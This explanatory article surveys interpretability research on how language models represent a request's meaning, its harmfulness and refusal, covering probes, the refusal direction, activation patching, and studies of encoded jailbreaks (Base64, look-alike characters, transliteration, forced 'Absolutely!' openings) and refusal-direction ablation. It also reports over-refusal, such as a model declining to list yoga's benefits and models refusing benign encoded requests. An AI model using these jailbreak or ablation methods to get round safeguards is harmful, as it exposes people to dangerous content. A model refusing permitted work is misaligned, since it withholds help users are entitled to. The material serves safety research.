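# Understanding a Request and Recognising It as Harmful: Where the Two Come Apart Inside Language Models

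## What do understanding a request, recognising harm and refusing mean inside a model?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts which piece of text is likely to come next. Companies that make chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train these models further to follow instructions and decline harmful ones. When an assistant declines to explain how to steal someone's identity, people naturally describe it as they would a person, saying that it understood the question, saw the harm in it and said no. Researchers who study the model's internal computation have reason to treat understanding, recognising harm and refusing as three separate quantities, because one can occur without another.

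Comprehension means that the model represents what the request asks for, and that this can be shown by a test that doesn't depend on harm, such as correctly paraphrasing an encoded question. Harmfulness recognition means that the model's internal states distinguish the request from harmless ones because of its harm. Refusal means that the model declines, in its output, to do what the request asks. An ordinary reply shows only whether the model refused. Two of these dissociate when one is present or changes while the other is absent or stays the same.

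### From text to hidden states

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Colosseum" takes four of them in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*, a paper about a tool with which non-experts can explore a model's internals. Each token starts out as a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, and a stack of layers revises that vector step by step. Write $h_i^{(l)}$ for the vector of token $i$ after layer $l$. Leaving out some normalisation, layer $l$ computes

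$$\tilde h_i = h_i^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(h_1^{(l-1)},\dots,h_i^{(l-1)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(l)} = \tilde h_i + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde h_i).$$

The attention term (Attn) brings in information from other tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one token at a time. The vector $h_i^{(l)}$ is the token's hidden state, also called the residual-stream activation because every layer adds to a running total. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state of the final token into a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and runs again.

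Each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. In "How do I kill a Python process?", the hidden state at "kill" contains nothing about Python, because that word comes later. The last instruction token, which is the final token of the user's own text, is therefore the first whose hidden state can reflect the whole request.

The prompt continues after the user's request ends. Chat software wraps every message in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The markers after the request have no content of their own, but the model computes hidden states for them too, and those states can draw on the entire request. The final marker is the last token of the prompt. The model computes the first word of its answer directly from the hidden state at that token, so if the reply is going to open with "I'm sorry", that state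 must contain the information by the last layer. Many studies of harm and refusal take their measurements at either the last token of the request or the last token of the prompt.

### Reading a hidden state

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the standard way to read a property from a model. The researcher runs the model on labelled inputs, saves the hidden states, and trains a separate small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from them. A linear probe, the simplest kind, takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and compares it with a threshold. Simplicity helps because a powerful classifier can memorise its training examples and score well whatever the hidden states contain. To check for this, the researcher can scramble the labels and train again. If the probe does nearly as well on the scrambled labels, its original score is weak evidence about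 the model.

In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers, one of them linear, to separate malicious questions from normal ones using only the last token's hidden state at each layer. They tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy was little better than chance before the first layer, approached 80% after it, and passed 95% a few layers later. Results were about the same for models without safety training as for their safety-trained versions, which suggests that the distinction does not depend on having learned to refuse. The experiment did not measure comprehension. Its evidence on harm recognition is also not conclusive, because the malicious questions came from published test sets while other language models wrote the normal ones, so differences in style could have helped the classifiers.

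A direction can also come from plain averages. Take two groups of prompts, $A$ and $B$, and subtract the mean hidden state of one from that of the other, at a fixed layer and token:

$$d = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x), \qquad \hat d = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}.$$

If $A$ holds harmful requests and $B$ harmless ones, $d$ is the harmfulness direction. A new prompt then gets a harmfulness score by projection, that is, by measuring how far its hidden state extends along the direction:

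$$s(x) = \hat d^{\top} h(x).$$

Some studies divide this by the length of $h(x)$, which gives the cosine similarity. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) does this with a refusal direction, where $A$ contains prompts that the model refused and $B$ contains prompts that it did not. The formula is the same in both uses, but the choice of groups determines what the direction can mean.

### Changing a hidden state

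Probes and projections only observe. To find out what a model does with a signal, researchers change it during a run and watch the output. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden states, or removes the direction altogether:

$$h' = h + \alpha \hat d, \qquad\qquad h' = h - (\hat d^{\top} h)\,\hat d.$$

The first formula moves the hidden state $h$ along the direction with strength $\alpha$. The second subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along the direction, which makes the projection score zero and leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged.

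Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe activation patching in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt and saves its hidden states, then runs it on a similar second prompt, overwrites a chosen hidden state with the saved one, and observes how the output changes. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes a sentence about the city of the Colosseum with "Rome". If the experimenter overwrites one mid-layer hidden state with the one for "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the model answers "Paris".

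Suppose a model refuses one prompt and answers a near-identical one. Patching a hidden state from the refused run into the answered run tests whether that state is sufficient to cause refusal. Patching in the other direction tests whether the original state was necessary, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. For example, if refusal needs two signals together, removing either one prevents it, but adding only one doesn't cause it. Patching also traces only what differs between the two prompts, so if they differ in topic as well as in harm, the patch carries both differences.

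### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used these tools on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model they averaged hidden states over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at every template token after the instruction. This gave many candidate directions, and they kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed, best induced it when added, and least disturbed other behaviour.

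Removing the direction at all layers and tokens made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful test instructions and produce unsafe text instead. Adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless instructions. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list yoga's health benefits on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

A model that calls yoga dangerous may have been pushed towards refusing, or towards treating the topic as harmful and refusing as a result. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might stand for "harm" or "danger", and that the name "refusal direction" describes only what it does. They found it by comparing harmful instructions with harmless ones, which cannot separate the two explanations. Chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful instructions and answer nearly all harmless ones, so the two groups differ in both harm and refusal.

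Invented numbers make the problem concrete. Let hidden states have two coordinates instead of thousands, and let four equally large groups of prompts have these averages:

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (4, 3) | (4, −1) |
| Harmless | (0, 3) | (0, −1) |

The hidden states of harmful prompts average (4, 1) and those of harmless prompts (0, 1). The difference is (4, 0), so the harmfulness direction runs along the first axis. Refused prompts average (2, 3) and answered ones (2, −1), so the refusal direction runs along the second axis. A plain request for a forged prescription has hidden state (4, 3), and the same request framed as a scene in a play has (4, −1). Both have a harmfulness score of 4, but the refusal score is 3 for the plain request and −1 for the scene. If the model refuses whenever the refusal score exceeds 1, it refuses the plain request and writes the scene.

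An experimenter who had only the top-left and bottom-right groups would compute a difference of (4, 4), a diagonal that mixes harm and refusal equally. On it, the plain request scores about 4.9. The scene scores about 2.1, exactly halfway between the two groups' averages, so a detector with its threshold at that midpoint could not assign it to either group.

Removing the refusal direction from the plain request moves it from (4, 3) to (4, 0). The model now answers. The harmfulness score stays at 4 because the two directions are at right angles. If they had a cosine similarity of 0.1, removing a refusal score of 3 would also lower the harmfulness score by 0.3.

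Later work separated harmfulness and refusal in real models. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found distinct directions for the two, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 for Llama 2 in Zhao and colleagues' slides. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them has a similar effect. The 2024 result still shows that one direction can be enough to switch refusal on or off, but it does not show that a model has only one such direction.

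### Why a readable signal need not be a used one

A successful probe shows that a model's hidden states contain information, but not that the model uses it. As Belinkov explains, the researcher trains the probe after the model has been trained, and the probe plays no part in the model's own computation. The clearest demonstrations of this problem involve properties other than harm.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. A linear probe could tell from BERT's hidden states whether a word began a phrase, with 85% accuracy against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. They then removed every direction that allowed a linear probe to do this. This did not reduce BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.00% to 94.21%. Removing detailed part-of-speech information, which was also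 easy to read, brought accuracy down to 12%. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 56%, so much of the damage came from losing that particular information.

A model can also use information that probes recover poorly, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a signal is absent or unused. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model that counts objects. In its middle layers, probes recovered the total count poorly from the image patches showing objects, yet patching the hidden states at those positions changed the model's answer. In the final layers, probes read the count from the same positions with over 90% accuracy, but patching them had no effect.

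In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to safety. They told Gemma-2-9B to give wrong answers to true-or-false questions and examined a probe that reads truth from the model's hidden states. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into many simpler features, and ranked the features in two ways: by their weight in the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on probe weight and 1% for random features.

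A monitor can use a harmfulness signal that the model itself does not use, provided the signal tracks harm. But before researchers can cite that signal to explain why the model refused, they need to intervene on it and show that refusal depends on it.

### Five cases

The idea that a model could understand a request while its safety training fails predates most of this internal evidence. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two hypotheses for why they work. One was mismatched generalisation, which means that safety training covers a much narrower range of inputs than the enormous and varied body of text from which a model learns its abilities. Some inputs will therefore be within the model's abilities but outside the range its safety training covers.

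Their clearest example was Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 34% of 32 harmful prompts when the request was in Base64 and the prompt asked for an encoded reply, compared with 3% in plain English. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, gave unclear responses 91% of the time, apparently because it could not read the text. GPT-4's greater ability had made it vulnerable, and Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a request written in it.

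Their other hypothesis, competing objectives, concerns prompts that set the training to follow instructions against the training to refuse, for instance by demanding that the reply begin with a cheerful "Absolutely!". It is tempting to conclude that such a prompt leaves harmfulness recognition intact while Base64 prevents it. But the models were proprietary, and the outputs alone could not confirm this. Crossing the three quantities gives the cases that such an inquiry has to tell apart ("flagged" is short for harmfulness recognition):

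| Case | Comprehension | Harmfulness recognition | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood, flagged and refused | Yes | Yes | A refusal |
| Understood and flagged but answered | Yes | Yes | A harmful answer |
| Understood but not flagged | Yes | No | A harmful answer |
| Not understood and answered | No | No | An off-topic or useless answer |
| Refused without being understood | No | No | A refusal |

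A model may answer a harmful request that it has flagged as harmful, or one that it understands but has not flagged. The two failures look identical from outside because both produce a harmful answer. In the invented coordinates, the first request is at (4, −1), where a threshold on the harmfulness score can catch it before the model writes anything. The second is at (0, −1), the same position as ordinary harmless prompts. It lacks the harmfulness signal, so any threshold that catches it would also stop harmless prompts. Catching it requires a detector that recovers the meaning of the request and judges it separately, or one that inspects the answer. A developer cannot choose between these defences knowing only that a jailbreak succeeded.

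An evaluator that only checks whether the model refused can count an answer as a successful jailbreak even when the model did not understand the request. Wei and colleagues give the example of a model that explains how to make a bath bomb when the user asked about a bomb.

A model can also refuse a request it hasn't understood. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent encoded prompts to four open models, pairing each set of 100 harmful requests with 100 benign ones on matching themes. Mistral-7B refused every request written in mathematical bold letters, harmful or benign, and its measured ability to decode that alphabet was zero. A test with only the harmful requests would have given it a perfect safety score. Zhang and colleagues therefore report the harm gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on matched benign ones.

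In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of harmful requests and 10% of benign ones, a harm gap of 0.82. When look-alike characters replaced the ordinary letters, inside a prompt announcing an encoding, it refused 99% of both. Much of the change came from the announcement, since the same prompt around unaltered text raised refusal of benign requests to 83%. The model could usually still decode the altered text, so it had not lost comprehension, but its refusals no longer tracked harm. The refusal rates cannot show whether it had stopped recognising harm or whether that recognition had stopped influencing the output. Zhang and colleagues tried to find out with a probe but withdrew the attempt.

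## How can we tell whether a model has understood a request?

A relevant, accurate answer shows that a model understood a request, but a refusal doesn't. Mistral-7B refused every request in an alphabet it could not read. Bin Safi points out in *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) that if refusals count as evidence of reading, the claim that models refuse the harmful requests they read becomes partly true by definition. A test of comprehension therefore has to measure something other than whether the model complied.

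### Asking for the request back

The most direct test is to ask the model to decode or restate the request without acting on it. When the request is encoded, the experimenter has the original text and can compare the model's answer with it, without judging whether the request is harmful. Bin Safi gave six open models 200 harmful Hindi requests, spelled in Latin letters by a fixed scheme, and asked them to rewrite each one in ordinary Hindi script. Five of the models each produced text with a character similarity of at least 0.5 to the original (1 is identical) for at least 97.5% of the requests. The sixth, with only one billion parameters, did so for 22.5%.

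A model can pass this test without understanding the sentence by converting symbols one at a time, much as a person can read aloud in a language they don't speak. A model that does understand the sentence can still fail if it paraphrases loosely or declines to repeat harmful text. Results also depend on the scoring rule. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the harm gap, at first accepted only near-exact matches, so one wrong word could count as a failure. A more tolerant rule changed 328 results across two models from "could not decode" to "decoded", and changed none in the other direction.

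A multiple-choice test gives the model no chance to refuse, because the model never generates a reply. Bin Safi showed models a rewritten request with four candidate meanings and read the probabilities of the letters A to D where the reply would begin. The wrong options were the requests that shared the most words with the right one. Each question appeared four times, with the right option in a different position each time, because small models tend to favour particular letters. As a check, some questions offered a word-for-word copy of the request as the right option, and Bin Safi discarded the six of 18 combinations of model and script that failed it.

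Qwen3-4B chose the right meaning from four options in 78.5% of trials for Arabic requests written in Latin letters, compared with 25% for guessing. Part of that score may come from matching sounds, which the Latin spelling preserves. The model scored 56.5% when the options were in English, which removes that shortcut. It scored 97.5% when matching requests in ordinary Arabic script to the same English options, so translation was not the main obstacle. The test only required the model to recognise the right meaning, which is easier than producing it.

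### Asking what the request is for

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, set a more open task. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests in seven languages and asked for a one-sentence English summary of each, with instructions neither to fulfil the request nor to refuse it. GPT-4o then compared the summary with the English original. It accepted summaries that made the request sound harmless, provided the task and its target were right, so a model could pass without recognising any harm. (The prompt also asked whether the request was harmful, which is a separate measurement.)

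| Language | Four open models, 3–14B | Two open models, 27–31B | Four closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Chinese | 93.6% | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| Hindi | 82.3% | 95.1% | 97.8% |
| Haitian Creole | 48.4% | 83.4% | 91.8% |
| Swahili | 44.0% | 78.2% | 90.8% |
| Lao | 27.1% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
| Igbo | 10.0% | 60.1% | 73.5% |

The smaller models recovered almost every goal in English but averaged only 10.0% to 48.4% in the four languages with less text on the web. Results varied widely between models. In Swahili, Llama-3.1-8B recovered 75.9% of goals and Qwen-2.5-3B recovered 8.1%. Bad translations explain little of the shortfall, since keeping only the Igbo requests that passed the strictest translation checks raised recovery from 10.0% to 14.2%. The rates exclude replies with no readable summary (49 to 114 of 1,184 per language for the smaller models), so they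 may slightly overstate comprehension. The closed models included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced.

A model can seem safe because it fails to understand harmful requests and so gives harmless answers. Nawal and colleagues also had the models answer harmful requests after fetching a web page, and used another model to classify the answers that were not harmful. Among these answers from the smaller models, 70.1% were refusals when the request was in English, compared with 27.3% when it was in Igbo. Another 71.1% of the harmless answers to Igbo requests were generic, mistaken or garbled.

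A model's summary of a request can also be right about its aim but wrong about its severity. *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 240 text strings from web requests, most of them attacks. The models had to name the type of attack, explain its aim, identify any disguise and rate its severity. They were generally good at naming and explaining attacks, and worst at rating severity. In a separate detection task, failures of understanding accounted for only 12.5% to 50% of the attacks they missed. A goal-recovery test measures whether the model grasped the aim, but not how serious the model considers it.

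### The harm-gap study

Comprehension tests are more informative when researchers also count how often the model refuses harmful and harmless requests. In their September 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues took 100 harmful requests and matched benign ones from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The matched requests share a topic, such as defamation, so a model that treats the two sets differently is not reacting to the topic alone.

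They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Tülu-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model received both sets in three conditions:

- **Plaintext:** the request as written.
- **Template only:** the request in ordinary letters, after a sentence announcing that it is encoded.
- **Encoded:** the same announcement, followed by the request with look-alike characters in place of some letters.

That makes six groups of 100 prompts per model. The harm gap in each condition is the difference between two refusal rates:

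$$\Delta = r_{\text{harmful}} - r_{\text{benign}}.$$

For Llama, $\Delta$ falls from $0.92 - 0.10 = 0.82$ in plaintext to $0.99 - 0.99 = 0.00$ when encoded. For Qwen, it falls by 0.20, from $0.92 - 0.11 = 0.81$ to $0.91 - 0.30 = 0.61$.

| Model | Harmful requests refused (plaintext, encoded) | Benign requests refused (plaintext, encoded) | Harm gap (plaintext, encoded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92, 0.99 | 0.10, 0.99 | 0.82, 0.00 |
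| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92, 0.91 | 0.11, 0.30 | 0.81, 0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.95, 0.93 | 0.16, 0.48 | 0.79, 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.38, 0.91 | 0.01, 0.63 | 0.37, 0.28 |

The four models refused encoded harmful requests at similar rates, from 0.91 to 0.99, but their responses to the benign requests show how different they are. The loss of harm gap was statistically clear for every model except Mistral.

Zhang and colleagues ran the template-only condition separately, and it shows that the cause differs between the models. Llama's gap fell from 0.83 to 0.16 with the announcement alone, and to −0.01 when the characters changed as well. Qwen's gap fell by only 0.02 with the announcement and by a further 0.25 when the characters changed.

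### What the decoding check rules out

A model might refuse more benign requests under an encoding because it reads them less well. The harm gap would then shrink even if the model's sensitivity to harm had not changed. Zhang and colleagues could not rule this out at first because they had measured decoding only on harmful requests. They then measured it on both harmful and benign requests, using two encodings that most of the models could read and two that none could.

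In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and encoding, decoding rates for harmful and benign requests differed by no more than 2 percentage points. The exception was Tülu-3 with look-alike characters, which decoded 88% of the harmful requests and 78% of the benign ones. Llama refused 99% of the requests in each set, even though it could decode most of them. Its refusals therefore can't be explained by an inability to read the text or by one set being harder to read than the other.

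With the unreadable encodings, decoding was 0.00 and refusal was close to 1.00 on both sets. The harm gap is again about zero, but here the model has recovered nothing that could distinguish a harmful request from a benign one. Refusal is so high partly because of the scoring. The judge, another language model, had instructions to count a reply as a refusal if it merely repeated the encoded text or was irrelevant to the request. When Zhang and colleagues gave it replies consisting only of encoded text, it counted all 1,500 as refusals.

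Because of this scoring rule, some of the refusals in the main results may be confused answers. Two other models labelled a sample of the replies, and by their estimates 63% and 49% of the judge's "refusals" were repetitions or irrelevant text. Leaving out the repetitions changed Llama's harm gap for look-alike characters by only 0.002, but that check did not remove irrelevant replies.

The second readable encoding, mathematical bold letters, gave different results. Llama refused 0.59 of harmful requests and 0.41 of benign ones, a gap of 0.18. The gap was 0.38 for Tülu-3 and 0.77 for Qwen, close to Qwen's plaintext value. All three models decoded the bold letters perfectly, but they had also decoded at least 0.88 of the harmful requests in look-alike characters. Better reading can therefore hardly explain why Llama refused 0.99 of benign requests in look-alike characters and 0.41 in bold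 letters. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the loss depends on the model and the encoding together, but do not identify the mechanism. They report no harm gap for Mistral because it could not read the bold letters at all.

Across three published stages of Tülu 3's training, the plaintext gap rose from 0.55 to 0.80 and the encoded gap from 0.20 to 0.46. Both improved, but the encoded gap stayed about as far below the plaintext gap, by 0.35 at the first stage and 0.34 at the last. Refusal of encoded harmful requests fell from 0.99 to 0.94 over the same stages, so a benchmark without benign requests would not have shown the improvement.

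### The withdrawn explanation

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models still recognised harm under the encoding by training a linear probe on the plaintext requests and applying it to the encoded versions. The probe separated harmful from benign requests almost perfectly in all four models, which suggested that the models still recognised harm but that this recognition was not leading them to refuse.

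They later withdrew this result because the encoded prompts were disguised versions of the requests used to train the probe. When a model can decode a prompt, its hidden state resembles the one for the plaintext original, so the probe could score well by matching individual requests. The researchers tested it again on requests they had kept out of training. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. The AUROC was 0.62 to 0.81, lower than on unseen plaintext. That hints at a weakened harm signal, but Zhang and colleagues do not claim one, since they had only 100 requests per set and had not intervened on the hidden states.

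A model may have understood a request even when a probe fails to detect its content. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied two content guards, which are separate classifiers that screen prompts for a chat model. A standard significance test suggested that their probe could read harmful content through 17 of 19 encodings in one guard and 12 in the other. After they controlled for prompt length and for the probe's scores on undecodable text, only four encodings remained for each guard. They recorded the others as unmeasured, because the model may hold the content in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

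Harm probes also depend on the model understanding the request. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to read five ciphers. Their existing probes for dangerous biology requests then reached an AUROC of about 0.96 to 0.99 on enciphered text without being retrained.

### Able to read, but not reading

Decoding tests measure whether a model can work out what a request means when asked to, but it may not do so when answering the request. Qwen3-4B identified the meaning of Arabic requests written in Latin letters in 78.5% of trials, but gave a relevant answer or a refusal to only 4% of the same requests. Across ten models, Bin Safi found that 64.2% of replies to such requests were about something else, compared with 1.2% for the same requests in Arabic script. Specific harmful content appeared in 1.0% of all 12,000 replies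 in the study, so counting every non-refusal as a successful jailbreak would badly overstate the danger.

Bin Safi then had models decode a request and sent each model's own decoding back to it as a new request. Refusal rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and script. Gemma-3-4B's refusal rate for Hindi requests in Latin letters rose from 34% to 86%, while it refused 100% of requests in ordinary Hindi script. The method depends on good decoding. Llama-3.2-3B garbled English text that had digits in place of some letters, and its refusal rate fell from 74% to 42%. For many of these requests, then, the model failed to refuse because it had not read the original text, and it could refuse the harmful content once the text was readable.

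In the harm-gap study, Llama could decode the look-alike characters when asked, but this does not show that it understood the requests when it refused them.

### Reading hidden states as words

Finding out what a model represents while it is answering requires looking at its hidden states during that run. The logit lens takes the conversion of hidden states into next-token probabilities, which normally follows the last layer, and applies it after an earlier layer $l$:

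$$p_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_i^{(l)})\big).$$

Here $W_U$ is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, $\mathrm{norm}$ is the model's final rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researcher gets a ranked list of tokens for each layer and position, without extra training or labels.

The lens often produces nonsense in early layers, because training doesn't require their hidden states to suit the final conversion. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that tokens outside the thousand most common dominated the lens's top predictions in early layers. This is probably because there are tens of thousands of such tokens, so an uninformative readout will usually pick one of them. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, used the lens only on the last ten layers for similar reasons.

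A variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer before converting the hidden state to words. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) gives the example of "It was the best of times, it was the". The ordinary lens showed the model working towards "worst" only in layers 9 to 11, while the tuned lens showed it six layers earlier. A blank readout from the ordinary lens is therefore poor evidence that a model has not understood something. A clear readout also does not prove that the model uses what appears there. Lincroft and colleagues note that later layers may overwrite the top word, and that information the model relies on may never reach the top of the list.

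In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) tested the lens on encoded text. They trained a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to write its intermediate reasoning in ROT-13, a simple substitution cipher, and its final answers in English. They asked it 50 multi-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. The model answered 72% of them correctly.

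As the model wrote each enciphered word, the lens often showed the English equivalent, most reliably in the intermediate-to-late layers and peaking around layer 58 of 80. Fang and Marks joined the top words together, had a small model turn them into prose, and had a larger one grade the result against the real reasoning. Transcripts from layer 58 scored far higher than those from layer 40, and dropping low-confidence words improved them further. One filtered transcript includes "figure out capital city state where US president".

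Meaning can first appear in an earlier layer than the one where the lens works best. Fang and Marks also recorded the hidden state that a name such as "Sally Ride" produces in plain English and looked for similar states during the enciphered reasoning. The match was clearest around layer 20, well before the layer where the lens worked best.

The experiment included no harmful requests and did not measure refusal. It also applied the lens to text the model was writing, and the lens is designed to reveal the next word. At the end of a user's encoded request, the lens shows candidates for what comes next, which may not restate the request. Fang and Marks add that their training method may have left the model's English representations largely intact, and that a model that developed its own code might not use English words internally at all.

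## In which layers do a request's meaning and its harmfulness appear?

If a model judged a request's harmfulness before working out its meaning, its safety would depend on an incomplete understanding of the request. Researchers have looked for this order by examining hidden states layer by layer, but their results conflict. Some find a harm signal within the first few layers of a model with about thirty, others find it in the middle layers, and one 2025 study reports that models assess safety before they understand the request. Much of the conflict arises because the studies measured different quantities with different tools, and few measured comprehension.

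### The 2024 account

Zhou and colleagues found that classifiers could tell malicious questions from normal ones after a few layers. They proposed that a safety-trained model works in three stages, in which early layers separate the two kinds of request, middle layers attach a negative tone to malicious requests and a positive one to normal requests, and the last layers turn that tone into the opening words of a refusal or an answer.

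The evidence for the middle stage came from the logit lens. In Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 32 layers, the lens gave nonsense in the early layers, then words with a positive or negative tone from about layer 16 to layer 24. In the version of the model without safety training, the middle layers gave the same kind of formatting word, such as "answer", for both harmful and harmless requests.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how consistently a model's middle layers produced the same few words for different malicious requests. Across seven chat models, jailbreaks and plain malicious requests tended to succeed less often on models with greater consistency (correlations of −0.81 and −0.52, respectively). Seven models is a small sample. The tone may also not be a separate stage from refusal, because a negative word at the end of a prompt may be an early form of the refusal.

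In a further experiment, they replaced the last token's hidden state at layer 23 with one from a normal request, such as asking for help editing photos, while the model chose its first word. Llama-3-8B then answered 23.6% of malicious requests, up from 0.2%, and Vicuna-7B answered 78.8%, up from 11.4%. They concluded that jailbreaks work by breaking the link between early recognition and middle-layer tone. But the new state also carried every other difference between the two prompts, so the experiment does not show that tone caused the change.

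### What the first layers can contain

A harm signal in the first layer cannot reflect much understanding of the request. By then, the last token has received information from the rest of the prompt through only one attention step, which mixes the vectors of individual tokens before any layer has interpreted them in context. The token "bomb", for example, contributes the same vector whether it follows "bath" or "pipe". A classifier that detects harmful requests at this layer may be using little more than a list of the prompt's words.

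With a chat template, every prompt ends in the same token, so before the first layer all prompts have the same hidden state at that token. Zhou and colleagues took the classifiers' chance-level accuracy at this point as evidence that the classifiers were too weak to overfit, but even a strong classifier would have scored at chance.

Later layers appear to respond to more abstract kinds of harm. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, used sparse autoencoders to find which features of Llama-3.1-8B became active on harmful requests at four of its 32 layers:

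| Layer | Main focus | Examples of features |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Individual words and their immediate context | Spoofing, lying, spying |
| 7 | Concrete harmful scenarios | Hoaxes, crimes, making bombs or guns |
| 11 | Harmful intent and deception | Fraud, illicit requests, hiding evidence |
| 15 | Broad violations of safety policy | Illegal activities, abuse and hate, evasion |

The layers' responses also varied with the subject of the request. Layer 3 reacted weakly and about equally to malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation. Layer 7 reacted strongly to drugs and phishing, and layer 11 reacted most strongly to phishing.

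This account makes the early results easier to interpret, because a classifier could succeed at layer 3 by detecting suspicious words and at layer 11 by detecting signs of intent. The account is only suggestive, though, because the features are representative examples with descriptive labels and the analysis covered only harmful requests. A feature labelled "making bombs or guns" might respond just as strongly to a question about the history of bomb disposal. The analysis also did not test whether the model had understood what each request asked for.

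### Why the first layer depends on the method

Even with the same model and prompts, the layer at which harmfulness becomes detectable depends on the classifier. Zhou and colleagues used two kinds of classifier, a linear one and a small neural network with 100 units, to sort prompts into normal requests, plain malicious requests and jailbreaks. Guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

| Model | Classifier | After 1 layer | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
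|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Linear | 85.3% | 90.9% | 98.0% | 98.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Small network | 97.1% | 97.1% | 98.2% | 98.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | Linear | 39.1% | 62.4% | 88.4% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | Small network | 97.8% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Linear | 72.2% | 76.7% | 82.2% | 90.2% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Small network | 97.3% | 98.7% | 98.9% | 98.9% |

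In Mistral-7B, the linear classifier performed close to chance after one layer, while the small network was almost always right. The information was already there, but not in a form that a weighted sum could use. The layer at which harm "appears" therefore depends partly on the classifier.

Harmfulness appears in later layers when measured by overall similarity. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) compared the cosine similarity between pairs of normal requests with that between normal and malicious requests. The two similarities were close in the lower layers and diverged from the middle layers onwards. The paper takes this to mean that lower layers cannot identify malicious content.

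High cosine similarity between normal and malicious requests in the early layers does not rule out a difference that a linear probe could detect, because cosine similarity compares whole hidden states. Suppose a normal request has the state (10, 0) and a malicious one has (10, 0.5). Their cosine similarity is 0.999 because the first number is so much larger than the second. But if requests of the same kind differ by only about 0.05 on the second number, a linear probe can separate the two kinds without error. The early layers may hold a small but reliable difference like this, which grows large enough in the middle layers to affect overall similarity.

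Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, grouped 1,176 harmful prompts and as many benign ones by the similarity of their hidden states, without using labels. Rumbelow then counted how many harmful prompts fell into groups with no benign members. In the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, at least 98% did from layer 12 onwards. In the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, the share peaked at 99.2% at layer 18 and then fell.

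The versions without chat training did much worse, reaching at most 53% for Llama and 23% for Gemma. But Zhou and colleagues had found harm about as easy to detect in models without safety training. Both results can be right, because a trained classifier can pick out a faint difference, whereas unlabelled grouping sorts prompts by their most prominent features. Chat training may therefore make an existing harm signal more prominent instead of creating it.

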